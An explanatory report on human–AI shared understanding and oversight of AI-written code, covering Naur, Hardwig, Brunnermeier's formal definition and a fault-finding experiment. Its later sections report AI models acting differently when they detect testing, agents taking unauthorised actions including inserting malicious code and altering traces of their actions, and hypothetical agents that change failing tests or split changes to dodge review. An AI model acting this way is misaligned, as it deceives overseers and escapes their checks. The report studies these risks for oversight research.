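# Shared knowledge between humans and AI systems, and human oversight of what machines produce

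## What it means for people and an AI system to share knowledge

People and an AI system share an understanding of a subject when both represent it similarly enough that each can interpret and judge the other's claims about it. This now matters in practice because AI systems write computer code, mathematical proofs and research that people use without reading all of it. Someone still has to decide whether to accept such work, take responsibility for it if it fails, and revise it when circumstances change. Software engineers and researchers in human factors (how people work with machines) and interpretability (what goes on inside AI models) have studied parts of the problem.

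In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer at an online shop wants to stop it from charging customers twice when their connection drops. She gives the job to an AI agent, a program that can read files, write code and run it with little supervision. The agent changes 400 lines in nine files, and the automated tests pass. After reading the agent's summary and skimming the code for ten minutes, she sees nothing odd and approves the change, and the double charges stop.

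Programmers have a set procedure for that approval. A product's code is kept in a shared code base, and anyone who wants to change it submits a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line against the old version and explains its purpose. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, asks questions, may demand corrections, and approves or rejects it. After approval, the team merges the change, making it part of the product. Review catches mistakes and also spreads knowledge, since at least one person besides the writer learns what the change does. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria in Canada, recommends code review to teams as a regular chance to rebuild their shared understanding of a system. If an AI agent writes the code and a person only skims it, there may be no one who has that understanding.

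### Two sets and four regions

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, an image that dates back to *Beyond interpretability*, her 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR. One circle, H, holds what humans represent. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which Kim co-wrote, describes this as concepts, knowledge and the capabilities they enable. The other circle, M, holds the equivalent for machines. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only machines know. Whatever neither knows lies outside both circles. A machine "knows" something, in this sense, if it carries the information in a form it can use for a task. This definition doesn't depend on whether machines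 have minds.

| Region | Notation | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Known to both | M∩H | How a payment request works, and what the tests check |
| Known to people only | H−M | The finance team refunds double charges by hand every Friday, and nobody ever wrote that down |
| Known to the machine only | M−H | The new code works only if two other parts of the system start in a certain order; the agent relied on this and left it out of the summary |
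| Known to neither | outside both | A rare fault in the payment company's software that nobody has yet triggered |

The start-up order is machine-only knowledge merely because nobody has looked, and a competent colleague could grasp it in an afternoon. Kim (2023) gives a harder case in *Alignment and Interpretability*. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both him and the commentators. Kim says players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. Studying the move more closely does not help much, because people lack the concept behind it. Most AI-written code is probably more like the start-up order than move 37, so people could understand it with enough time, but a reviewer may have only ten minutes.

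The best evidence on whether these regions exist comes from chess, which has clear winners, numerical ratings and little dispute about who the human experts are. The program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could still be read off its internal activations with good accuracy, so an overlap can arise even when no one tried to create it. To study the machine-only region, Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero 17,184 positions and compared the activations produced by its own games with those produced by grandmasters' games. In late layers of the network, the activations from its own games spanned more independent dimensions. The number of dimensions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but the result is what one would expect if AlphaZero used some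 concepts that the grandmasters' games do not contain.

Items move between regions in different ways. The Friday refunds would have entered the overlap if the engineer had put one sentence about them in her request. Because she didn't, the finance team may keep refunding charges that no longer occur. Other items need more than a sentence. Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that only grows with time. To convey it, she would first have to tell the listener a good deal about Korean culture. For an item to pass from the AI system to people, someone has to learn it by reading the code, questioning the agent or studying worked examples. Schut and colleagues showed four top grandmasters what AlphaZero would play in chosen positions, and afterwards the players found more of its moves in positions they had not seen. Kim says there were also concepts that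 none of them picked up, and she thinks some of M may be out of reach for human intelligence as it is.

Creating new words is another way for people and an AI system to share knowledge. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, taught a language model new words for human concepts, such as the length of an answer, and coined a word for the model's own concept of a good answer. They also warn that a concept can seem shared when it is not. For example, researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of a text and named it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name can lead people to assume that the network's category matches theirs, but it probably differs in ways nobody has identified.

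The overlap can also lose items when people forget, change jobs, or stop reading what they receive. And it can grow while covering a smaller share of what the machine produces. Suppose the engineer used to understand eight of the ten changes an agent made each week and now understands ten of fifty. She understands two more changes a week, but her share has dropped from four fifths to one fifth.

People disagree about whether the gap between human and machine knowledge will close by itself as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues fairly describe the argument that it will: in a few years, language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code, and the knowledge they share with people grew throughout. They reply that this happened while machines were approaching human level, whereas a machine that surpasses people does, by definition, something people do not yet know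 how to do. The reply is sound, but a machine may surpass people at one task and still become easier to talk to about a hundred others. Neither side offers a measurement of shared knowledge across all tasks.

### From having a result to being able to change it

The engineer has a working change, but she may not know that it is correct, understand why it works, or be able to modify it safely. She has some grounds for thinking it is correct, since the tests passed and the complaints stopped, though tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Understanding why it works would mean, roughly, being able to explain how the new code prevents a double charge and what would happen under different conditions. Modifying it safely, for example when the shop adds a second payment company next spring, requires still more, because she would have to see which parts she must change and which she must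 leave alone.

A person can know that a result is correct without understanding why, or the reverse. A mathematician may know from a machine-checked proof that a theorem holds but have no idea why it does. An engineer may understand exactly why a design ought to work and still be wrong that a program based on it works, because there is an error in one line of code.

The classic account of what it takes to change a program safely is *Programming as Theory Building* by the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985). It argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of something means being able to do it well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can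 say which feature of the outside world each part of the text corresponds to, and why each part is as it is. She can also respond sensibly when someone wants the program to do something new, because she sees how the new demand resembles what the program already handles. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this sense of resemblance, any more than rules capture how people recognise a face.

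Naur's main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the full program text, the design notes and the first group's advice. In several major instances, they still proposed additions that ignored features already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. The additions would have worked as patches but wrecked the design. Members of the first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, other programmers took over without the first group's guidance. Naur reports that after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but it had so many shapeless additions that it no longer did any good.

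He therefore described programs as alive or dead. A program is alive while a team that has its theory stays in charge of it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may go on running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", but conceded that a team would seldom have to work from documents alone and that attempts at revival are at best costly. He preferred to let a new team discard the text and start again.

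Naur's evidence is limited to two cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, the compiler and a monitoring system of some 200,000 lines whose faults only its long-standing programmers could readily diagnose. He complained that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments, and the complaint applies to his own view as well. The compiler case shows that good documents failed to convey the design to capable, motivated readers. It does not show that the missing insight was impossible to express, since the first group expressed a fair amount of it when asked. The weaker claim, that the documents were not enough, is still a problem for the engineer, because she has the text but nobody on her team did the work of building the theory.

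In February 2026, Storey applied Naur's idea to work with AI agents, using an example from her own teaching. By the seventh or eighth week of a course, one team of students could not make even simple changes to their product without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when questioned further, no one could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. She describes this as cognitive debt, a gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it. This is a single anecdote, and it does not depend on AI. The problem arose because the students had moved fast, which agents let everyone do.

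Perhaps the agent has the program's theory instead. Naur's test concerns what the holder can do, and an agent that explains and justifies each part of the program and extends it well would pass much of that test, although Naur himself held that a program's theory is inseparable from human beings. Even then, the program is alive in his sense only while the agent remains available and its answers are right, and the engineer cannot independently check those answers. The same worry applies outside software wherever people must later adapt a result. Naur's example was Newtonian mechanics, which a student has not mastered until she can recognise new situations that it fits. The loss is smaller where people use a result once and never modify it.

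### Knowing the system and knowing its output

Besides the change itself, the engineer may or may not know things about the agent, such as which files and passwords it can reach, what kinds of mistake it tends to make, and whether it alters failing tests to make them pass. Neither kind of knowledge replaces the other. She could read all 400 lines carefully and miss that the agent had copied customer data elsewhere while it worked. Knowing its habits thoroughly might still not tell her whether this particular change is sound.

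Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reproduces, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and, in a separate clause, that they be able to intervene in its operation or halt it. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise calls for people to be aware of an AI system's status, confidence and limits as well as the task. It also expects people and machines to interpret the same information through quite different mental models.

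People can learn about an AI system by talking with it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should build up a picture of what its user knows and use it to help the user understand the model better. If only the first part succeeds, the model reliably anticipates the person while the person systematically misreads the model. Kim and colleagues concede that the method suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive.

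In this report, oversight is deliberate work by people who monitor an AI system's operation and output and step in to reduce risk, a definition condensed from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a result and bear the consequences if it does harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control depends on who holds it and at what level. The shop's owners may therefore be in control of their business while the engineer has lost control of the payment code.

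The engineer is a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human gives authorisation, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model. Being in the loop does not guarantee that she can do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) use four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so ("epistemic access"), self-control, and the motivation to do the work properly. The engineer could have rejected the change, she was sober and awake, and she cares about her customers, but she lacked epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation gives people responsibility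 without the means to prevent harm. A reviewer who can reject a change but cannot tell when to do so is close to that situation.

### Actual and perceived shared understanding

In *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) studied perceived shared understanding between people and AI agents. They treat actual shared understanding as an alignment in what two parties know, how they organise that knowledge and what meanings they attach to it. Perceived shared understanding is a person's impression that this alignment exists, and either can occur without the other.

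In one study, 162 users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, pasted in a successful or an unsuccessful exchange and described how they and the AI had seemed to understand the situation similarly and differently. Their answers contained eight themes. Five came up in descriptions of both similarity and difference: whether the AI grasped the words and the intention, whether it pursued the same goals in a similar way, whether the conversation flowed, whether the outcome was satisfying, and whether the replies fitted the context. The other three came up only in descriptions of difference: missing humanlike abilities, technical limits, and suspicion. The participants were a convenience sample, 103 of them students, and the study covered only one chatbot. It describes what the feeling of shared understanding consists of but does not measure how much the users' understanding actually overlapped with the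 machine's.

Much of the list concerns how smoothly things went, so a fluent summary and a test run without failures would satisfy most of it. The engineer had both. The entries on suspicion are even more of a problem. One participant asked about books of account, grew suspicious when the reply included several unfamiliar ones, and kept only those they already knew. That is a reasonable defence against invented answers, but a poor way to learn from a machine, because it discards everything in M−H, including the correct items.

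Liang and Banks suggest that the perception probably matters more socially than whether the AI really understands. That may be true for companionship, but in oversight actual understanding has to matter more, because a reviewer who feels understood has less reason to check. Actual overlap is harder to assess than perceived overlap. The National Academies call shared mental models difficult to measure objectively, but cite well-tested measures of situation awareness, a narrower concept that covers whether people perceive what is going on around them, comprehend it and can project what comes next. A comparable test for the engineer would be to ask her, before she approves the new code, what it will do if the connection drops halfway through a refund, and then to run it and check her answer.

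## When people can safely rely on what they do not understand

An engineer who can predict what her payment code will do cannot do the same for the database beneath it, the compiler that translated it or the aspirin in her desk drawer. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) treats this as normal for anyone who holds many beliefs. Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it takes years of training to understand.

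Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it if they have good reasons to believe that someone else does. This holds even if they could never follow that evidence themselves. Their reasons concern the other person, however, and not the claim itself. For example, a patient who finds out that her cardiologist trained at a good hospital has learned nothing new about her heart. The chain of trust therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

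Hardwig says that a layperson should usually defer to an expert, because a conclusion she reaches from casual reading will be worse than the expert's. She can ask other experts about the one she relies on, but she then relies on them too. She may still reject the expert's testimony on the ground that he has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself and will discover any bias. Where even the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement if she can.

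Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then measured some 300,000 events to find the 47 they needed. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced, and none could make the changes in theory that the result might require, because they were all experimentalists. Hardwig leaves the reader to decide whether people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or whether the community knows something that no single member does.

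On either description, somebody did each step and can answer questions about it. The engineer's chain of trust is less clear, because she has the passing tests but only the agent worked through all 400 lines. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend Hardwig's point to such agents. They propose that trust should rest on an agent's demonstrated competence, on whether others can show it to be wrong, and on its conduct as a source of knowledge. They leave open whether such agents have beliefs.

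Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, are stricter. They accept dependence on a human expert because someone in the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When no human understands an output, the community lacks that understanding. They report Ortmann's contrary view that relying on AI requires only established reliability, and answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge but that science also aims at understanding. This is a good answer about the purpose of science, but it is no objection to a shop that only wants the double charges to stop. Heidari and Mohseni themselves allow doctors to use treatments without a full account of the mechanism, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. Clinical trials established the reliability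 of those treatments.

### Steps that no person can follow

In the physics paper, each step was obscure to most of the authors but clear to a few. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, describes processes that remain obscure however people divide the work. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if, given the kind of being she is, she could not know them all. Most computer simulations are opaque in this stronger sense, because they run more calculations, faster, than any person or group could reproduce. The engineer's 400 lines are opaque to her only until she studies them, but she could not come to understand the neural network that wrote them in the same way.

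Humphreys concluded that computational science pushes people away from the centre of inquiry and leaves them to judge methods that exceed their abilities. He later extended this worry to neural networks, which construct internal representations that may match no human concept. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) replies that scientists keep more control than Humphreys suggests. He adapts two conditions from the debate on meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires that a method respond to the standards of its field, and "tracing" requires that at least one scientist can explain, in the field's own terms, how the method reached its result. Both conditions come in degrees. A classifier that calls a scan cancerous because of non-medical information left in the image fails the tracking condition.

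Ratti's strongest example comes from cancer genomics. The inner features of a large model do not correspond to biological entities and processes, so biologists cannot turn the model into an account of how a cancer works. They can still use it to sort tumours into molecular classes and check those classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that people make many decisions that shape a model whatever happens inside it, such as what data to collect, what makes the data representative, and whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. He concedes that models also influence biologists, who turn towards questions of prediction when their models predict well but explain badly.

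The tumour case is convincing because the laboratory measurements do not come from the model. The point about design decisions is less convincing. It applies to a research group that trains its own classifier, but not to the engineer at the shop, who chose none of her agent's training data. Even a group that chose its data well would still have to check whether a particular output is right.

### How much understanding a question needs

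Sorting tumours takes less understanding than explaining them, so the amount a person needs depends on what she wants to know. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, gives this idea an exact form. His paper, which he wrote for the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole in August 2026, defines understanding relative to a question. A question fixes the quantity *a* that someone wants to know, the interventions and changes of circumstance *i* under which the answer has to hold, and a tolerance ε within which two answers count as the same. Let M be a person's representation of the subject, which could be a mental picture or a written summary. Let M′ be a correct refinement of M, meaning a version with more true detail. M suffices for the question if

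‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct refinement M′ and every relevant *i*. In other words, no further true detail would move the answer far enough to matter. M may leave out nearly everything, and it need not be a true model of the world.

Here is an invented example. The shop keeps a cached balance for each gift card, a stored copy that saves asking the database every time. An agent has written the code for this, and its summary says that the balance customers see is at most 60 seconds old. The engineer wants to know the greatest possible age, to within 5 seconds, under normal load, at peak load and when the database fails. The code is a correct refinement of the summary, and it gives these answers:

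| Condition *i* | Summary, a(M, i) | Code, a(M′, i) | Difference | Within ε = 5 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 60 s | 60 s | 0 s | Yes |
| Peak load | 60 s | 60 s | 0 s | Yes |
| Database failure | 60 s | 600 s | 540 s | No |

For this code, the summary is adequate for the two ordinary conditions but not for the third. A colleague who asks only about busy Saturdays can rely on it, but someone deciding whether customers may spend gift cards during an outage can't, because a customer might be able to spend the same £20 twice within ten minutes. If the balances were used only for a monthly report, a tolerance of an hour might be enough, and the summary would be adequate for all three conditions. The reader can't tell from the summary alone which situation she is in.

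Brunnermeier builds his other definitions on this one. In shared understanding, each party can interpret and judge the other's claims, but the parties need not agree or be right. Two bond traders can have shared understanding and still disagree if they have seen different data, and they can both be wrong. Most economic theory assumes common understanding, in which each party also knows that they have shared understanding, knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

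Understanding is asymmetric for a class of questions if one party understands how the other will respond, but the other systematically misreads the first because its best available picture of the first fails the test above. The gift-card summary is a milder problem, which economists call asymmetric information. The agent's code contains a fact about seconds and databases that the engineer lacks but would grasp at once if anyone told her.

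A group has collective understanding if its members' partial representations pass the test when combined through institutions that each member can justifiably trust. That trust is justified only if each part is understood by at least one member and the institutions can evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences. This definition spells out the conditions under which Hardwig's knowing community works. It excludes a machine-checked proof that no mathematician can absorb, a case Brunnermeier takes from Terence Tao, and it would exclude the engineer's payment code as long as nobody reads it.

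### Aspirin and Move 37

Brunnermeier gives aspirin as his example of safe reliance. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned its effects from clinical observation and statistics. A deeper account of how it works came only in 1971 and, he says, refined the earlier understanding without changing how doctors prescribed the drug. People could rely on that limited understanding because they trusted the institutions that had validated aspirin, and because aspirin does not "adapt, strategize, or fabricate evidence about itself".

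Those seven decades of evidence cover only the uses and kinds of patients that doctors had studied. Aspirin was also the same compound every time, so what happened to one patient was evidence about what the next patient's pill would do. By contrast, every change an AI agent writes is new. The track record is only for the agent that wrote it, and that agent may be different after an update. Much the same is true of AI-written legal advice or research, where each piece of work is a one-off.

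Brunnermeier's example of asymmetric understanding is Move 37, from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo's valuation of the position turned out to be sound. Brunnermeier says that once the commentators absorbed the move's logic, a translation existed and the asymmetry disappeared. Been Kim is less optimistic and holds that players still do not know how to generalise the move. Brunnermeier's definition allows both views, because the commentators' account may be enough to explain why the move worked in that game but not enough to determine when to play one like it.

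### When a good record misleads

A good record is a reason to rely on something only if whatever produced the good results will keep producing them. People can make that inference without understanding how the thing works, as they did with aspirin, but it can fail when conditions change. Brunnermeier imagines a trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates, which learns simply to hold long-dated bonds because that always paid. Its record looks excellent until rates rise, and then it keeps pursuing the wrong aim competently.

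Adaptive behaviour makes this worse, because the precautions people take become part of the conditions. If the shop has a second engineer read every change longer than 200 lines, an agent that learns from what gets approved quickly may begin to split its work into smaller changes. Last year's figures on the safety of small changes would then no longer describe the new ones. Statistical relationships shift when a new policy gives people reason to behave differently, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

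A system that behaves strategically can influence the record used to judge it. In deliberately constructed experiments that Brunnermeier cites, some AI models, unlike a pill in a clinical trial, changed their behaviour in response to cues that they were being monitored or tested. A system that can do this may pass a test without being safe in use. He adds that the experiments do not show how common such behaviour is in ordinary deployment. He also describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, run with the developers' cyber safeguards disabled, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and altered the traces of its earlier actions to make them look innocent. Judging such a system by outcomes requires at least a record that it cannot rewrite.

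Human experts also behave strategically. A surgeon may take more care when an inspector is in the room, and most of Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer to experts are ways in which experts mislead people. Patients can still rely on surgeons because other surgeons can read the notes, recognise a departure from good practice and have the offender struck off. Strategic behaviour therefore makes AI output unsafe to rely on only when nobody can check the AI's work, recognise bad practice and act on it in a similar way.

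### Weak points in the argument

Brunnermeier calls his exercise speculative and his paper a working outline. He studies an extreme scenario, and his proposals for financial regulation and central banks address that scenario. He thinks AI's advantages probably outweigh the risks.

He also points out that his criterion can refute a claim to understanding but never certify it. One correct refinement that overturns the answer refutes the claim. However many refinements leave the answer intact, another might still overturn it. Suppose the engineer reads the gift-card code and corrects the summary to cover database failures. A month later a colleague discovers that the clocks on two servers disagree by 20 seconds, which puts even the row for normal load outside the 5-second tolerance. The same could happen to a doctor's understanding of a drug, so this limit is not specific to AI. But it means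 that nobody can use the formula to clear a system for use. The formula is better suited to finding what a summary leaves out, provided someone thinks of the right conditions to ask about.

The weakest part is the claim that people cannot translate what the AI knows. The paper's introduction says they cannot do so "even in principle", but its review of the computer science says only that current methods often fail to explain a complex decision faithfully and that explainability is a matter of degree. In the central example, Move 37, translation succeeded at least in part, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also picked up some of its ideas. The example also falls short of the definition because it shows that AlphaGo judged the game better than the experts did, while the definition requires that the machine can anticipate the people it deals with. To support that, Brunnermeier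 relies mostly on the fact that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing.

Even if these objections hold, a translation can come too late to help the person who needs it. Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person at a particular moment. A translation that arrived after the game was no use to Lee Sedol, and a late one would not help a reviewer who has ten minutes and must decide today.

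### Compilers, telescopes and chatbots

A common-sense reply to all of this is that programmers stopped reading machine code long ago. They write in a programming language, and hardly anyone looks at the compiler's output. If an AI agent plays the same role as a compiler, reading the code it produces is a waste of an engineer's time.

A programming language has rules for what each construct must do, so a correct compiler produces machine code that gives the output the programmer's text specifies under every condition the rules cover. A programmer who understands her text therefore understands enough to answer questions about output. She may not understand enough to answer questions about speed, and specialists then look at the machine code. With an AI agent, the engineer works from a request or a summary in English. No rules define what "stop charging customers twice" requires when a refund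 is half complete, and many different programs would fit the sentence, so the agent has to decide what to do, and the engineer may not learn that it made a decision.

Compilers have faults too, but so many projects use the same compiler that its faults tend to be found, and its maintainers can trace a fault to a particular line and fix it for everyone. Unlike a compiler, an agent may write two different programs in response to the same request. This difference seems minor, though people sometimes treat it as the main one. If the agent wrote the same program every time, an engineer who didn't read it would still understand it no better. Relying on an agent would be much more like relying on a compiler if the engineer could state exactly what the code must do and have something other than the agent check it.

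Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding is a matter of degree and that nobody has to understand everything, as long as the community can still explain, defend and contest its results. They are answering an argument similar to the compiler argument, which says that science already seems to accept a loss of understanding because few researchers compute by hand what their statistical software computes. Standard statistical software easily meets their condition because statisticians know the methods it runs, but a finding that only a model could explain would not.

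*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that AI output differs more deeply from an instrument's, because a language model continues text plausibly without ever evaluating whether what it produces is true. A search engine gave people several documents to compare, but a chatbot gives them one fluent answer, so they feel that they know something without having judged it themselves. The paper calls this condition "Epistemia". *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) accepts the warning but rejects the reasoning behind it. It points out that a telescope does not perceive as an observer does and a statistical procedure does not understand its variables, yet both serve science because people control the inputs, contest the outputs and take responsibility for how they use them.

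Cabitza and Colombo have the better case on whether reliance can be safe. A test for double charges works no matter what went on inside the machine. But their argument applies only to output that goes through such checks, and much of it does not. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people usually adjust their trust in a washing machine by using it over time, whereas many now treat generative AI as an expert authority on tasks as different as programming and summarising patient consultations.

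### Deferring on conditions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what a person should do with her own reasons when an AI system has proved more reliable than she is. One view is that she should set them aside, because mixing in her own judgment would bring back her errors. Lange sees the appeal of this policy but thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for AI. The system may have missed something she knows, and its good record makes it tempting to assume that it hasn't. It also shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that helps people spot a bad expert. And if she gives up her reasons for an unexplained verdict, she has nothing left with which to judge the next one.

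He proposes instead that the engineer treat the output as one weighty reason among others and defer to it by default, with four exceptions. She should not defer if the task lies outside the domain in which the agent has proved reliable, if there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors, or if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees. She should also not defer if she has reasons of her own that the agent plausibly did not consider, such as the Friday refunds that nobody wrote down.

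Lange concludes that few current systems qualify for this kind of deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Medical imaging tools come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote, but that alone would not change his conclusion, which depends as much on validation and checking as on ability.

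Lange's proposal is sensible, but it is closer to the view it replaces than he suggests, because a user who finds no exception still defers. He also expects it to protect people's skills by keeping them engaged, but his rule is for rational users, and he gives no evidence that busy users follow it. None of the four exceptions clearly covers a system that performs well because it recognises that it is being tested. Hardwig allowed laypeople to reject a witness who was not speaking in good faith, and the engineer needs a similar right.

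The exceptions also require knowledge that the person who most needs them is least likely to have. An engineer who has been through a database failure will think to ask what happens to the gift-card balances during one. A new colleague who has only the summary knows of no errors, hears no disagreement and has no reasons of her own to doubt it. If the agent has a good record on such code, under Lange's rule she should defer, and she will be wrong by nine minutes during the next outage.

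## What people understand of code an AI wrote for them

The new colleague who had only the summary would probably have known how the gift-card code handles outages if she had written it herself. Code that reads a stored balance has to handle a database outage, so whoever writes it has to choose how old a balance may get. Someone reading the finished code can skim past the line that sets this limit because it already works.

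### What writing teaches the writer

Programmers rely on a mental model, a picture of a program's parts and behaviour that lets them predict what it will do. They build this model as a by-product of writing the code, as they read the request, choose an approach, turn it into statements, run them, see them fail, guess why and try again. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) attribute much of what unaided programmers learned in their experiment to running into errors and resolving them alone. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) argue that someone who wrote a piece of code can later compare it with what she remembers writing and why, while someone who has never seen it must trace it step by step and judge it against the task description.

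A person who works with an AI system still reads the request, writes a prompt and decides whether to keep the result. She no longer chooses between approaches or writes the code herself, and she misses many of the failed runs. How much she misses depends on the tool. A chat assistant gives her a block of code that she has to paste in, connect to the rest of the program and sometimes repair. An agent edits the files itself and may run the tests and correct its errors before she looks.

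One would therefore expect people to understand AI-written code less well than their own but better than a stranger's, and to understand it least when the tool did the most. Experiments support the first expectation fairly well and the second less firmly.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers had rarely measured how well programmers understand code they produced themselves. Oertel and colleagues checked a published survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured this. They then ran such an experiment, led from the University of Rostock, with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers.

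Each participant received three small Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. Participants solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so nobody had a reason to memorise the code. Every solution had to pass the researchers' tests.

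The experimenter then planted faults in the code, such as a number that was off by one, a reversed condition or a plus sign in place of a minus. Each person searched for four faults in the code they had written alone, four in the code they had made with the chat, and five in a ready-made solution to the task they had only read about. They had no AI, search engine or other aid.

| | Own code | Code made with AI chat | Unseen code |
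|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Wrong markings, as a share of all markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People took about 2.7 times as long per fault with unseen code as with code they had written themselves. The modelled times are adjusted for task, order and programming skill. One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison and says that people took 268% longer with their own code.

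Participants did modestly better with code they had written themselves than with code made with the chat. They found 124 of 140 faults in the first and 112 of 140 in the second, or about one more missed fault for every three people. They also spent less time per fault on self-written code, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 38% less, so the direction of the difference is reasonably well supported but its size is not. The difference between the chat code and the unseen code is much larger and more certain. By this measure, people who had prompted for a solution, judged it and fitted it in knew it far better than a stranger would.

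Programming was also faster with the chat, taking 14 minutes 31 seconds on average, compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. If only time matters, saving ten minutes is worth 30 extra seconds of searching. In payment code, though, a single missed fault can do harm that far outweighs the ten minutes saved.

Some of the advantage of self-written code was memory. Participants said they had recognised 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the chat code. They searched soon after writing, so the experiment didn't measure how much of this advantage would remain after a month. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have partly measured recall, but argue that a developer returning to a program draws on both memory and comprehension. This is true, but the two may fade at different rates.

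How people used the chat also seems to have mattered. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers measured how much of each final solution came straight from the AI's replies and how much of the task description the person had copied into the prompts. People who did more of either kind of copying were slower to find faults, and the combination was associated with a greater delay than the separate effects would suggest. People who rated themselves as more proficient with AI tools were also slower. But participants chose how much to copy, and those who found the task dull or difficult may have copied more and would perhaps have understood less anyway.

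Before the search, 33 participants rated how well they understood their own code and the chat code on a scale from 1 to 5. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher and 3 rated the chat code higher. The ratings were somewhat informative, since each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault. However, 24 participants gave their own code a 5 and 17 gave the chat code a 5, so the scale left little room for differences. In interviews after the search, every participant agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. The researchers warn that participants could guess the study's purpose by then, which may have influenced their answers. Some impressions were also unreliable. For example, one participant found human-written code easier to follow and cited the unseen solution, which an AI had also written.

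Participants did not appear to spend any of the ten minutes they saved on extra checking. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in what they did to verify the two solutions. Ten of them, including one who said "Tests pass, zap, done", admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

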